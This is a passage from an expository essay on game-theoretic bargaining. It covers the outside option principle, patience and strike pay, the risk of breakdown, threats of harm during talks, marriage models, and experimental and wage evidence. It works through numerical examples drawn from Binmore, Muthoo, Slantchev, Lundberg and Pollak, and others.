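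This veto need not protect the worker, who would get 0.474 without an arbitrator when δ is 0.9. In one equilibrium, the firm offers 0.29 and the worker accepts. If the worker refused and proposed arbitration, the firm would agree, because it prefers 0.69 now to 0.71 a round later, and the worker would still get 0.29. A counter-offer would bring the worker 0.31 a round later, which is worth only 0.279 now. There is another equilibrium at the usual 0.474, and it becomes the only one if arbitration costs each side more than about 0.016. Here too, the weaker party does badly only if the way out is nearly free.

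Arbitrators also tend to look at what each side has already conceded. In a 1997 model by Compte and Jehiel, as Adamuz Peña describes it, a concession increases what the other side would get by opting out. This can force the parties to concede in small steps, which delays agreement.

### When the way out is another buyer

The principle can also fail in Abreu and Manea's model, where the seller's outside option when bargaining with one buyer is to bargain with another. In each round the seller chooses a buyer, and a coin toss decides which of the two proposes a price. Suppose the high buyer values the item at *h* = 10, the low buyer values it at *l* = 6, and the discount factor is δ = 0.99. The principle predicts that the seller gets the larger of *h*/2 and *l*, which is 6, and she can expect 5.94 if nobody's behaviour depends on the past.

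Abreu and Manea show that if behaviour can depend on earlier rounds, the expected price with very patient players can be anything from 5 to 10.

The price can fall below 6 if the seller keeps returning to whichever buyer she last bargained with. At the extreme, she always goes back to the high buyer after failing to agree with him, so he bargains as if he had no rival and the price is 5. She could approach the low buyer instead, but after a failed round with him she would return to him with probability 0.96. Because the low buyer would be almost sure to get the item eventually, he would have no reason to bid up to 6. He would pay about 5, so the seller gains nothing by switching.

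The price can exceed 6 if the seller can punish a refusal. When the high buyer turns down her offer, the seller spends *T* rounds with the low buyer, exchanging offers that neither accepts, before returning to the high buyer. A refusal by the high buyer delays their bargaining by *T* + 1 rounds, while a refusal by the seller delays it by one. If the players are very patient, the price is (*T* + 1)/(*T* + 2) of the high buyer's value. That price is 6.67 with one round of punishment, 7.50 with two and 9 with eight.

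The seller has a reason to carry out the punishment. If she returned to the high buyer early, everyone would assume that ordinary bargaining had resumed, and the price would be about 6. By waiting, she can get close to 9. The low buyer never gets the item, and the same strategy works even if he values it at 3, when the principle would treat him as irrelevant.

In these equilibria the high buyer gives in at once and the punishment never happens. In others the punishment occurs, and the delay can destroy any share of the item's value below 40 per cent. In some equilibria the low buyer sometimes gets the item, although he values it less.

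The range of prices is narrower if the seller meets a random buyer in each round instead of choosing one. She can no longer avoid the high buyer for as long as she likes, so a low buyer who values the item at 3 has no effect and the price is 5. With *l* = 6 there are still many equilibria, and prices can get close to 10. Abreu and Manea construct an equilibrium with a price of about 5.82 and prove that no equilibrium price can fall below 5.50. The order of proposals also matters. If a buyer who refuses an offer always makes the next one, he can delay a sale to his rival, and the seller cannot get more than 5 from the high buyer.

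To restore the principle when the seller chooses whom to meet, Abreu and Manea add two conditions on behaviour. One is that a failed round with a buyer can multiply the odds that he eventually gets the item by at most some fixed factor *M*, which can be any size. The loyal seller breaks this condition. In the equilibrium of that type with a price of 5.5 and δ = 0.99, the odds that the seller sells to the high buyer are about 1 to 9 after a failed round with the low buyer. If she then approaches the high buyer and fails, the odds become about 445 to 1, roughly 4,000 times higher. This factor grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

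The other condition is that the seller never approaches a buyer hoping the talks will fail. Her expected payoff after a disagreement, discounted for the delay, must be less than her expected payoff before it. A seller who is punishing the high buyer breaks this condition, because she visits the low buyer only to use up time.

If both conditions hold, the price approaches 6 as the players become more patient, and the high buyer gets the item with a gain of 4. The limit on the odds by itself stops the price from falling below 6, but not from rising above it. The ban on hoping for failure does not by itself hold the price down to 6, although it is enough when *l* is less than *h*/2.

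These conditions are weaker than assuming that nobody remembers earlier rounds, but rationality alone does not imply them. Abreu and Manea "see no need to be dogmatic" about them, and leave researchers to judge which are reasonable in a given market. Neither habit they rule out seems far-fetched, since some sellers do keep returning to the customer they know, and some keep a buyer waiting while they negotiate with somebody else without seriously trying to reach a deal.

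## What decides the division when no outside option binds?

An outside option that does not bind does not change its holder's share. In most of the examples so far that share was close to half, because the firm and the worker were equally patient, earned nothing while they argued and had no reason to fear that the deal would fall through. When they differ in any of these respects, the side that loses less from another round of disagreement gets more.

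### Unequal patience

Suppose the firm's discount factor is δ₁ and the worker's is δ₂. The firm keeps *x* whenever it proposes, and the worker keeps *y* whenever the worker proposes. Each offers the other exactly what the other could get by refusing and making a proposal a round later:

1 − *x* = δ₂*y* and 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*.

Substituting for *y* gives *x* = 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁*x*), so

*x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

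If a round lasts a week, a firm with cash in the bank might have a discount factor of 0.99, and a worker with rent to pay might have one of 0.95. If the firm proposes first, it keeps (1 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.840 of the surplus and the worker gets 0.160. If the worker proposes first, the worker gets 0.168. A week's delay reduces a deal's value to the worker by only 5%, yet the worker gets about a sixth of the surplus in either case.

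The two sides settle on the division at which delay would cost them the same amount. A lost week costs the firm 1% of 0.840 and the worker 5% of 0.168, which is 0.0084 in each case. If the worker held out for half, a week's delay would cost the worker 0.025 and the firm only 0.005, so the worker would have more reason to give way.

Binmore and colleagues show in their survey that when the rounds are short, the division depends only on the ratio of the two sides' rates of impatience. A worker who loses value five times as fast as the firm gets a sixth, whether the weekly rates are 5% and 1% or 0.5% and 0.1%. If both sides are equally impatient, each gets half, however impatient they are.

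The result is more extreme under the fixed costs that Rubinstein considered, such as a weekly lawyer's fee. If a week costs the worker 0.02 and the firm 0.01, the worker gets only 0.01 even when proposing first. If the costs are equal, there are many equilibria, and in some of them agreement is delayed. A tiny difference in costs should not decide everything in practice, so treating delay as a percentage loss is probably the better guide.

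Muthoo concludes that a bargainer should lower its own cost of delay or raise the other side's before talks begin. Margaret Thatcher's government did this when it had the British Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before taking on the miners' union. Such preparations cost money, so they are easier for the richer side. Muthoo expects a poor country to settle trade talks on worse terms than a rich one because it needs the deal sooner, so the agreement widens the gap between them even though both gain.

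### Income during the talks

The strike pay in the first section raised the worker's share by half its value, and the same kind of calculation shows why. Suppose the job yields 1 per week for as long as the contract lasts, so that wages and strike pay are both weekly amounts. A worker who refuses the firm's offer gets strike pay of *r*₂ this week and *y* in every later week. With a discount factor of δ₂, this is worth the same as a steady (1 − δ₂)*r*₂ + δ₂*y*. The firm may also have an income during the strike, *r*₁, from selling what is in its warehouse. The two conditions become

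1 − *x* = (1 − δ₂)*r*₂ + δ₂*y* and 1 − *y* = (1 − δ₁)*r*₁ + δ₁*x*.

Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, gives the solution, which he adapted from a 1999 book by Muthoo and applied to states in conflict. If both sides are equally patient and their discount factors are near 1, the worker gets

*r*₂ + ½(1 − *r*₁ − *r*₂).

This is Nash's formula with the two incomes as the disagreement point. Without warehouse sales, raising the strike pay from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the worker's share from 0.6 to 0.65, an increase of half the extra strike pay. If the firm also earns 0.2 during the strike, a worker with strike pay of 0.2 gets half, because only the difference between the incomes matters.

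Strike pay of any size affects the division because the worker collects it by refusing an offer, without leaving the talks. The firm therefore has to allow for it in every offer, even though the two sides settle immediately and the union never pays it.

A worker who is less patient than the firm gains more than half of each extra pound of strike pay. For example, a worker who loses value from delay five times as fast as the firm gets a sixth of the total without strike pay. With strike pay worth 0.2 of the total, the same worker gets 0.2 plus a sixth of the remaining 0.8, which is a third. The worker's share rises by 0.167, or five-sixths of the strike pay. A union strike fund therefore raises the share most for the least patient members.

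### The risk that the talks collapse

In the 1986 model in which Binmore and colleagues let chance end the talks, waiting itself costs nothing. Suppose that after every refusal there is a probability *p* that the deal becomes impossible, and that the worker then falls back on *b*₂. Refusing the firm's offer brings the worker *y* with probability 1 − *p* and *b*₂ with probability *p*, so the firm has to offer

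1 − *x* = *pb*₂ + (1 − *p*)*y*.

This equation has the same form as the one for strike pay, with 1 − *p* in place of the discount factor and the fallback in place of the weekly income, so it has the same solution. With a fallback of 0.3 for the worker and nothing for the firm, Osborne's formula gives the worker 0.632 if *p* is 0.1 and 0.648 if *p* is 0.01. As *p* approaches zero, the share approaches the 0.65 of splitting the difference. A smaller risk weakens the pressure on both sides to settle, but the fallback remains just as important because its part in that pressure stays the same.

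In Muthoo's example of a house sale, the price depends on whether the talks end by accident or by choice. A seller would accept anything above £50,000 and a buyer would pay up to £70,000, so they would normally agree on £60,000. Each day, though, there is a tiny chance that the housing market will pick up, leaving the two with nothing to gain from each other. The seller would then make a profit of £3,000 with another buyer, and the buyer would gain £7,000 on another house. These fallbacks add up to £10,000, which leaves £10,000 of the £20,000 between their limits to share. If they share it equally, the price is £58,000. If the seller's fallback were £8,000, the price would be £60,500.

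Now suppose that nothing can go wrong with the market, but that each can make the same profit by walking away at any time. At £60,000 each gains £10,000, which is more than either could get by leaving, so the price stays at £60,000 whether the seller's alternative is worth £3,000 or £8,000. A fallback therefore counts in full toward the price when an accident might force the parties into it, but has no effect when they would have to choose it and would rather trade.

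Muthoo's other example is a thief who has stolen a million dollars and bargains with a corrupt policeman over a bribe. The policeman gets no bribe if he reports the thief, so his threat to do so is empty, and they split the million equally however severe the penalty for theft. But Muthoo also mentions that an honest policeman might turn up during the haggling. Suppose the thief would then lose the money and pay a $400,000 fine, and that fear of this is the only reason to hurry. The thief now has $400,000 more to lose than the corrupt policeman, and the bribe rises to $700,000. The fine raises the bribe here, although the corrupt policeman could not use it as a threat, because neither of them controls when the honest one arrives.

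Most bargainers settle both because they are impatient and because talks might collapse. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues weight the fallback by the share of the pressure to settle that comes from the risk of collapse. Suppose each side loses 5% of value for every week of delay, and the worker has a fallback of 0.3. If there is also a 5% chance of collapse each week, the fallback gets half weight and the worker gets 0.575. If the chance is 1%, the worker gets 0.525. The worker's share comes close to 0.65 only when the fear of collapse is much stronger than impatience.

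Attitudes to risk also affect the division. Osborne's version of the model measures payoffs by how much each party values them when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a worker values money by its square root, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much, while a firm values every pound equally. If both get nothing when talks collapse, Nash's solution gives the worker a third of the surplus. The firm can take advantage of the worker's greater dislike of the risk in refusing an offer.

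It is not always clear whether a breakdown in bargaining is an accident or a choice. Muthoo treats a negotiator who gets fed up and walks out as a random event, since nobody can tell when it will happen. A poor outside job offer may therefore help a short-tempered worker get a better deal, even though it would be useless to a calm worker. But the firm has to believe that the temper is real. If it thinks the worker chooses when to walk out, the walkout is an ordinary threat that the firm can ignore.

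### Harm while the talks go on

When both sides are equally patient, only the difference between their incomes matters, so a party gains as much by reducing the other side's income by 0.1 a week as by raising its own by 0.1. A party that could never win a fight therefore has some leverage if it can reduce the other side's income during a delay and the other side believes it will.

Slantchev models two states that already divide a steady flow of benefits and bargain over a new division. After every refusal, each can attack or keep the peace for that round. He assumes that fighting brings no direct gain and that both prefer peace. Suppose the status quo gives the stronger side 0.8 and the weaker side 0.2. If neither ever attacks, neither loses anything by refusing an offer, and the division stays the same.

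Suppose the weaker side can raid, which cuts the stronger side's income to 0.5 in that round however the stronger side responds. A raid also cuts the weaker side's own income from 0.2 to 0.1, so it would do better in that round not to raid. The threat can still be credible if the raid affects the terms of the later deal. In one of Slantchev's equilibria, the weaker side raids only after the stronger side refuses its offer. If it fails to raid then, both sides expect the talks to return to the status quo for good.

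With a discount factor of 0.9 on both sides, the stronger side then offers 0.342 and the weaker side accepts. If the stronger side had refused an offer instead, the weaker side would raid. Raiding now and getting 0.342 from the next round on is worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.342 = 0.318 to it, while holding back is worth 0.2. If both discount factors were 0.5, the deal would give the weaker side 0.3, and raiding would be worth exactly 0.2, the same as holding back. With discount factors below 0.5, the weaker side would not give up income today for better terms tomorrow, so the stronger side could ignore the threat.

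When both parties are very patient, the weaker side can get up to 0.35 in this example, which is a gain of half the harm it can do. But the stronger side can use the same strategy. If it can reduce the weaker side's income to 0.05, there is another equilibrium in which the weaker side gets only 0.125. Slantchev therefore distinguishes a state's ability to inflict costs, which raises the best terms it can hope for, from its ability to bear them, which raises the worst terms it may have to accept. Unequal patience also limits the gain. If the weaker side's discount factor is 0.95 and the stronger side's is 0.99, the weaker side can get at most about 0.25.

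These threats can also lead to actual fighting. Fernandez and Glazer (1989), in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, modelled a union that bargains over a wage contract and decides in every round whether to strike. They found equilibria in which the union strikes for several rounds before the two sides agree, although both are rational and know everything relevant about each other. They thought the same mechanism could explain tariff wars, drawn-out debt negotiations and wars.

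Economists had usually explained strikes as the result of one side knowing something the other does not. Slantchev, whose model lets both sides inflict harm, explains how a fight can last even when neither side has secrets. Both sides make offers they know the other will refuse, fight until a certain round and then settle. Neither stops early, because both expect whoever stops first to get the worst settlement available. Suppose the two sides in the example will eventually agree on 0.25 and 0.75, neither gets anything while fighting, and both have a discount factor of 0.99. If the stronger side stopped at the start, it would have to settle for about 0.65. It would rather fight for about a dozen rounds, although an immediate deal at 0.75 would be better for both sides.

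Slantchev uses two wars as examples. In the summer of 1945 Japan still had more than two million men under arms. Its military leaders did not expect to defeat the United States, but they hoped heavy American losses in an invasion would win them better terms. Slantchev argues that they gave up this hope after the Soviet Union attacked and Japan's army in Manchuria collapsed, and he thinks this mattered more than the atomic bombs. He admits that his model cannot explain the change of mind, because the parties in it know from the start how much harm they can do. The same strategy worked for North Vietnam. An American report of 1967 concluded that North Vietnam was keeping its losses at a level it could sustain while drawing the United States into a war that the American public would eventually reject.

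A threat of this kind is believable only if carrying it out would leave the party better off than backing down, which takes patience when the harm hurts both sides. The party must also keep the means to do harm. France surrendered in 1940 after about 340,000 casualties, although it had suffered about 400,000 while holding Verdun in 1916. Slantchev attributes the difference to Germany having destroyed France's ability to hurt it. He thinks Germany promised not to take over the French fleet because France could still have carried on the war from Algiers. Finally, the harm has to stop when the parties agree, as it does in Slantchev's model, where a settlement ends the fighting for good. If the harm would continue after a deal, the stronger side would have no reason to concede anything to get one.

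Even when all these conditions hold, the theory does not predict that the weaker side will get better terms, because there is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever raids and the weaker side stays at 0.2. Slantchev concedes that having so many equilibria makes the model hard to test. Unlike a raid, an attack meant to impose a settlement and end the talks is a kind of outside option.

### A cold marriage and a divorce

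Marriage is a useful test case because the two ways of not cooperating are easy to tell apart. A couple who cannot agree may divorce, or may stay married and do little for each other. Early models of marriage as bargaining used divorce as the disagreement point. *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market* (Lundberg and Pollak, 1993) instead uses an uncooperative marriage, in which each spouse looks after a traditional sphere, such as the children or the family's income, without consulting the other.

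Suppose a couple who cooperate have 1 to share each week. In a cold marriage the wife would get 0.2 and the husband 0.4. After a divorce she would get 0.1 and he would get 0.2. If they split the gains from cooperation equally, she gets 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45 when divorce is the disagreement point and 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 when the cold marriage is. Both would be worse off divorced than in a cold marriage, so neither can convincingly threaten to leave.

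The choice of disagreement point matters for family policy. Suppose the husband's income of 0.4 includes a child allowance of 0.1, and the government decides to pay it to the mother instead. If the couple divorced, she would have the children and the allowance under either scheme, so a model based on divorce predicts no change. If the disagreement point is a cold marriage, the switch makes their incomes 0.3 each and raises her share of the cooperative marriage from 0.4 to 0.5. Lundberg and Pollak say that the switch can have this effect but need not. If the husband in a cold marriage would be giving his wife money for the children anyway, he can give her 0.1 less when she receives the allowance, and nothing changes.

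Muthoo applies the outside option principle to the same problem. If both spouses would do badly after a divorce, their positions in the cold marriage decide the division. But if the husband's prospects after a divorce improve to 0.7, he can credibly threaten to leave, so he gets 0.7 and the wife gets 0.3. Paying her the allowance then no longer helps her, because a better life in the cold marriage does not help her counter his threat.

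The two approaches disagree when the husband could get 0.45 after a divorce, which is more than his 0.4 in the cold marriage but less than the 0.6 he gets by cooperating. Under the outside option principle, the wife still gets 0.4. In a later chapter, *Separate-Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, Lundberg and Pollak suggest that the answer may depend on the law. If either spouse can end the marriage alone, the disagreement point is divorce, since the husband prefers that to a cold marriage, and the wife's share falls to 0.1 + 0.225 = 0.325. If both spouses have to consent, the disagreement point is the cold marriage, and she keeps 0.4.

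The difference arises because Lundberg and Pollak treat a failure to agree as final, while in the alternating-offers game the couple can always try again. Most couples who quarrel can make up the next day, which favours the principle. But Lundberg and Pollak doubt that spouses take turns making offers in any orderly way, and they point out that the results of such games depend on the exact rules.

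Muthoo suggests that governments can improve a wife's position by helping her earn a living, which improves her prospects after a divorce. But if both spouses' prospects improve too much, they may be better off apart. Good public child care instead strengthens her position inside the marriage, because she depends less on her husband's help when they are not cooperating.

Such gains may not extend beyond couples who are already married. Lundberg and Pollak show that if couples can make binding agreements before the wedding, future husbands will promise their wives less money, cutting the amount by exactly the value of the allowance. Without such agreements, paying the mother may change who marries. Where fewer women than men want to marry, marriage becomes more attractive to women and the number of marriages rises, but where men are in short supply, the number falls.

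## Do people bargain as the principle predicts?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether couples or firms really take turns making offers, but in a laboratory the experimenter sets the rules, the size of the surplus and what each player gets by leaving. The predictions of splitting the difference and the outside option principle can differ by up to a quarter of the surplus, so even a modest experiment should be able to tell them apart.

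In their 1989 experiment, Binmore and colleagues tested the principle against splitting the difference. They report in the abstract that the principle's prediction "performs well in comparison with the conventional predictor". This means that the deals fitted the principle better than they fitted splitting the difference, though many individual pairs may have followed neither. The experimenters had also derived the principle, so the result needed checking by others.

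### A rule of thumb that gives the same answer

A rule of thumb could explain such a result more simply. When two players are equally patient, the principle predicts that each gets half unless one of them could do better by leaving. People who have never thought about counter-offers could reach the same division by splitting equally and, if that would drive somebody away, giving that person just enough to stay. The 1989 result is therefore better evidence against splitting the difference than for strategic reasoning.

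The rule of thumb and the theory give different answers in other situations. The table shows the worker's share of a surplus of 1 when the firm gets nothing without a deal and the rounds are short. In the last two rows, the only reason to agree quickly is the risk that the talks collapse.

| Worker's position | Strategic prediction | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Equally patient, can leave for 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
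| Equally patient, can leave for 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loses value from delay five times as fast as the firm, can leave for 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Falls back on 0.3 if chance ends the talks | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Falls back on 0.6 if chance ends the talks | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Binmore, Morgan and colleagues (1991), in *Do people exploit their bargaining power?*, compared talks that end when a player chooses to walk out with talks that break down without anyone choosing it. With a fallback of 0.3, strategic players should settle differently in the two cases, while people who follow the rule of thumb should settle on half in both.

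### Fallbacks that people underuse

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, studied bargaining in which players received their disagreement payoffs only if they failed to agree. Both players knew the size of the surplus and both disagreement payoffs, and neither could leave early to collect their own. In this case the standard bargaining solutions, including Nash's, all split the gains from agreement equally, so with a surplus of 1 and disagreement payoffs of 0.4 and 0.1, they predict a division of 0.65 to 0.35.

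An extra 0.1 on a player's own disagreement payoff should therefore raise what that player gets by 0.05, and an extra 0.1 on the opponent's should reduce it by 0.05. Anbarci and Feltovich add the sizes of the two effects to measure how far people use their position. Players who follow the theory score 1, and players who always split equally score 0.

Two features of the design made people more likely to use their bargaining position. Players earned their disagreement payoffs by doing a simple, repetitive task, whereas most earlier experimenters had assigned them. And in about a quarter of the cases, one player's disagreement payoff was more than half of the surplus, so that player would have earned less from an equal split than from disagreement. Anbarci and Feltovich call this dominant bargaining power.

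They also compared two ways of bargaining. In the Nash demand game, each player names a share once, without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands fit within the surplus, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs. In unstructured bargaining, either player can make any number of proposals and accept any proposal from the other within a fixed time.

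When nobody had dominant power, people responded far less than predicted in the demand game. They responded more in unstructured bargaining, but still less than predicted. Dominant power strengthened the response under both sets of rules, but in the demand game it stayed well below the predicted level. Only players with dominant power in unstructured bargaining came close to using their position fully.

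Differences in bargaining skill or risk aversion do not explain the shortfall. If one player is a better bargainer and always takes, say, 70% of the gains, the two effects are 0.3 and 0.7, which still add up to 1. Anbarci and Feltovich had shown in earlier work that the standard models of risk aversion give a total of at least 1.

But an equal split can be rational when neither player has dominant power. A player with a disagreement payoff of 0.4 still gains by accepting 0.5. The theory's weakest requirement is that nobody takes less than they could get without a deal, which allows that player any share from 0.4 up to the point where the other would do better without a deal. The prediction of 0.65 also assumes that the players split equally whatever a deal adds to their combined disagreement payoffs. So the experiment is strong evidence against that assumption, and weaker evidence against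 the idea that people look after their own interests.

The full response under dominant power can also be read in two ways. A player with 0.6 facing someone with nothing gets 0.8 if the two share the gains equally, and 0.6 if they follow the rule of thumb. Under the rule of thumb, adding 0.1 to the player's own payoff raises what they get by 0.1 and adding 0.1 to the opponent's changes nothing, so the total response is again 1. Also, since the players had earned their payoffs, those with dominant power had probably done well at the task, which may have made them more comfortable asking for more.

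### Why half is hard to leave

Anbarci and Feltovich name two plausible reasons why people are drawn to equal splits, but take no position on the explanation. An equal split may be a focal point, a solution that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Or people may think it fair. Both reasons can apply at once.

The demand game shows how a focal point can hold even among selfish players. Suppose one player has a disagreement payoff of 0.4 and the other has nothing, and they might settle on either 0.5 each or 0.7 to 0.3. If the stronger player asks for 0.5, the demand succeeds whether the weaker player asks for 0.5 or 0.3. Asking for 0.7 succeeds only if the weaker player asks for 0.3, and otherwise leaves the stronger player with 0.4, so it is the better choice only if the chance of success is more than one in three. The weaker player can be sure of getting 0.3 by asking for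 it, and should ask for 0.5 only if the chance that the stronger player will do the same is above 60%.

Two players with no idea what to expect would therefore lean towards 0.7 to 0.3, since each needs less than even odds that the other will do the same. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called this property risk dominance, and here it gives the same division as splitting the difference. But suppose experience has taught both players that four people in five ask for half. The stronger player then expects 0.46 from asking for 0.7 and does better by asking for a safe 0.5. The weaker player expects 0.4 from asking for 0.5, which is better than a safe 0.3. Both players do best by asking for half, as most people already do, so the habit of splitting equally persists.

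Players with dominant power drop the habit of asking for half, because someone who can get 0.6 without a deal has no reason to ask for 0.5. The habit is also weaker when players can talk freely, because a player can propose 0.7 and try something else if it is refused. Anbarci and Feltovich cite a 2011 experiment by Feltovich and Swierzbinski in which the demand game led to fewer agreements than unstructured bargaining, and those agreements were closer to half each.

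Evidence from the ultimatum game suggests that equal splits keep their appeal even when nobody has to guess, so that explanation is probably incomplete. In this game one player proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a version by Güth and colleagues in which the proposer could demand 85% or one other share, which was 45%, 50% or 55% depending on the group. Proposers demanded 85% much less often when the alternative was 50% than when it was 45% or 55%. Someone who merely disliked unequal outcomes should have treated the three alternatives much alike.

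In a similar experiment by Falk and colleagues, responders rejected a demand for 80% much more often when the proposer could have asked for 50% than when the only alternative was 100%, 20% or another 80%. The money on offer was the same each time, so responders were apparently reacting to the proposer's decision to pass over an equal split.

People also care about how a division looks to others. Andreoni and Bernheim found that people kept closer to equal splits when others could blame them, rather than luck, for an unequal one. That may help explain the most extreme result that Anbarci and Feltovich report, from a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer. One player could get about 80% of the surplus without a deal while the other got little or nothing, but pairs often split the money equally, so the stronger player gave up roughly 30% of the surplus. This violates the part of the principle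 that seems safest, that players won't accept less than their outside option. But the pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a record of their agreement together, so Anbarci and Feltovich doubt that the result applies much to anonymous bargaining.

In 1985 Hoffman and Spitzer tested whether people would press their advantage if they had won it in a game of skill. Winning it made little difference by itself. People used their advantage when they had earned it and the instructions also told them that using it was acceptable, and the instructions had the larger effect. Wage negotiators usually have that permission, because colleagues expect a union official or a personnel manager to press for the best terms, while friends dividing a restaurant bill do not have it.

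Repeated play can change what people consider fair. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, people played the same demand game many times with changing partners, half the time in each role, and could see much of how the whole group had played before. The experimenters first trained each group to use one of four bargaining solutions, then tested whether the habit lasted. In the long run the median player chose the most profitable demand, often to within a fraction of a penny. When asked afterwards what would be fair, the median player gave an answer close to whatever the group had ended up doing.

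People arrive at the laboratory with a habit of splitting equally, which serves them well in most small dealings, but they can learn a different habit with enough practice and feedback. This weakens the view that a fixed sense of fairness drives the results. Most people negotiate a salary or the price of a house only a few times in their lives, so they get little such practice.

### Who may quit

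The theory's most surprising claims concern when a player may leave. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) tested the contrast that Binmore and colleagues drew between haggling face to face and making deals over the telephone. In the face-to-face version, the bazaar, only the player who has just refused an offer may leave. In the telephone version, which Sloof calls a high-tech market, a player whose proposal has been refused may leave too.

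Suppose the firm proposes first and can leave for 0.46, the worker can leave for 0.1, and both have a discount factor of 0.5. In the bazaar, a worker who refuses can offer the firm 0.46 in the next round and keep 0.54. That is worth 0.27 today, so the firm has to offer 0.27 and keeps 0.73. In the high-tech market, the firm can demand 0.9 and leave if the worker refuses. The worker should believe the threat, because the most the firm could get in the next round is 0.9, which is worth 0.45 today, less than the 0.46 from leaving. The worker would therefore never get to make a counter-offer, and so accepts 0.1.

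The rule of thumb predicts an equal split in both markets, since neither side could get more than half by leaving. Sloof found that the results confirmed the theory, with first proposers getting more in the high-tech market, once the analysis allowed for a significant fraction of players who dislike inequality.

Suppose the worker in the example is such a player and counts each unit by which the firm is ahead as a loss of half a unit. Accepting 0.1 while the firm gets 0.9 is then worth 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 to the worker. If the worker refuses and both leave, the worker gets 0.1 and the firm gets only 0.46, which is worth 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08 to the worker. So this worker refuses 0.1, and the firm has to offer at least 0.21 to get a deal. A firm that does not know whether a worker is like this may offer more than 0.1 to everyone.

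This makes Sloof's evidence weaker than a plain confirmation. Selfishness alone did not explain the behaviour, and a theory fits the data more easily if it can also adjust the number of people who dislike inequality. Still, the proposed cause is specific, and the ultimatum experiments give independent reason to think such people exist.

### Deals lost when one side can opt out

In the game used to prove the principle, the firm always offers enough to keep the worker. Binmore, Prouix and colleagues (1995), in *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, removed the chance to make a better offer after a refusal. One player claims a share of the surplus. At the same moment, the other either claims a share or opts out. Opting out gives that player a known payment and leaves the first with nothing. If both players make claims and the total is less than the surplus, each gets their claim plus half the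 remainder. If the total is more, both get nothing.

Any theory that assumes people find the efficient outcome predicts that the second player will stay in, because both players always prefer some division to an opt-out. In the experiment, players usually stayed in when the payment was small but often opted out when it was larger.

Staying in is risky, so the larger the opt-out payment, the less doubt about the other side it takes to make opting out the better choice. Suppose the second player would claim half and get it unless the first player claims more. If the opt-out payment is 0.1, staying in is better as long as the chance that the first player claims more is below 80%. If the payment is 0.45, opting out is better once that chance exceeds 10%.

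Binmore and colleagues also argue that trial and error teaches people to compete for a larger share better than it teaches them to keep opponents from opting out. When most opponents stay in, a first player who asks for slightly more usually gets it and learns to ask for more again. When most opponents are opting out, a first player who asks for less still gets nothing in most rounds, so first players are slow to learn that modest claims would bring opponents back. Under a payment of 0.1, claims can rise a lot before anyone leaves, but under a payment of 0.45 they can hardly rise at all.

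In the version published three years later, Binmore, Proulx and colleagues (1998) confirm that players often failed to reach efficient outcomes, and explain this as an equilibrium "achieved in an imperfect world". When this happens, the holder of the option loses little, because the payment is guaranteed, but the other player gets nothing. A firm that has one chance to make an offer may therefore lose a worker if it tries to match the worker's option exactly.

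### Wages

Wage bargaining involves much larger sums than experiments do, and the parties have less exact information about what everyone could get. Economists also cannot see most of it directly. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* cites two American cases from a 2003 study by Carpenter and Rudisill. Volvo Trucks used the possibility of moving production from Virginia to Mexico to win large wage concessions from its union. Halliburton's workers rejected its offers, and the company then moved from Maryland to Mexico.

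The principle explains the Volvo case if moving was worth more to the company than the existing terms. It explains Halliburton's move only if no wage would have satisfied both sides, or if the workers misjudged what moving was worth to the company. In the renegotiation model, a party may take its outside option even when both sides are fully informed. Two cases are not enough to show which account is right.

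The model also makes a prediction that researchers could in theory test with wage data. Suppose a worker produces 100 a week and earns 50, and a replacement would leave the firm with a profit of 20. The firm would pay up to 80 to keep the worker. If another employer offers 60, under the principle the firm will match the offer and pay 60. In the renegotiation model, the wage can end up anywhere from 60 to 80. Evidence that firms regularly pay more than the rival offer, when matching it would have been enough, would count against the principle.

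Labour economists have mostly debated unemployment, the alternative that standard models give the worker. In those models the wage gives workers what they would get without a job plus a share of the gains from hiring them, so wages fall in a recession, when new jobs are hard to find. In 2008 Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom argued that once a firm and a job-seeker have met and both stand to gain, neither can credibly threaten to go back to searching. They can only hold out for a better deal, so the wage depends on what delay costs each of them. Wages then respond less to unemployment, and firms have more reason to cut hiring when business is bad.

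Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer, Samuel Young and Josef Zweimüller studied whether wages respond to unemployment benefits in Austria, where a series of reforms changed benefits for some workers and not for others. They reported in 2020 that wages hardly moved when benefits changed.

The principle predicts that a rise in unemployment benefits leaves an employed worker's wage unchanged if the worker still wouldn't quit to claim them. Suppose a job is worth 100 a week to a firm, the firm and the worker are equally patient, and benefits rise from 30 to 40. Under the principle the wage stays at 50, because the worker would not quit for either amount. If they instead split the difference between the benefit and 100, the wage would rise from 65 to 70, though a realistic model would predict a smaller rise because most unemployed people find another job before long. The benefit is purely an outside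 option because the worker draws a wage, not benefits, while arguing about a raise.

For an unemployed person who draws the benefit while negotiating with a new employer, the benefit is instead an inside option, like strike pay, and the same increase should raise the wage from 65 to 70. But Jäger and his co-authors found little response among people hired out of unemployment either. The principle could explain this if turning down the job would cost the job-seeker the benefit, as it may where employment offices penalise people who refuse suitable work. Otherwise, the principle cannot explain the finding without some other account of how wages are set.

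Several such accounts also fit the result for people in work. Collective agreements set minimum pay for most Austrian jobs, and an agreement covering a whole industry will not follow changes in one worker's benefits. Many employers set a wage for the post and pay everyone in it about the same, without bargaining with individuals. And a skilled worker's real alternative may be a job with another firm. A change in benefits would then have little effect on what the employer must pay to keep the worker, so wages would hardly change even if the two sides split the difference between the job and the rival offer.

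## Can a way out that the other side cannot see help or hurt its holder?

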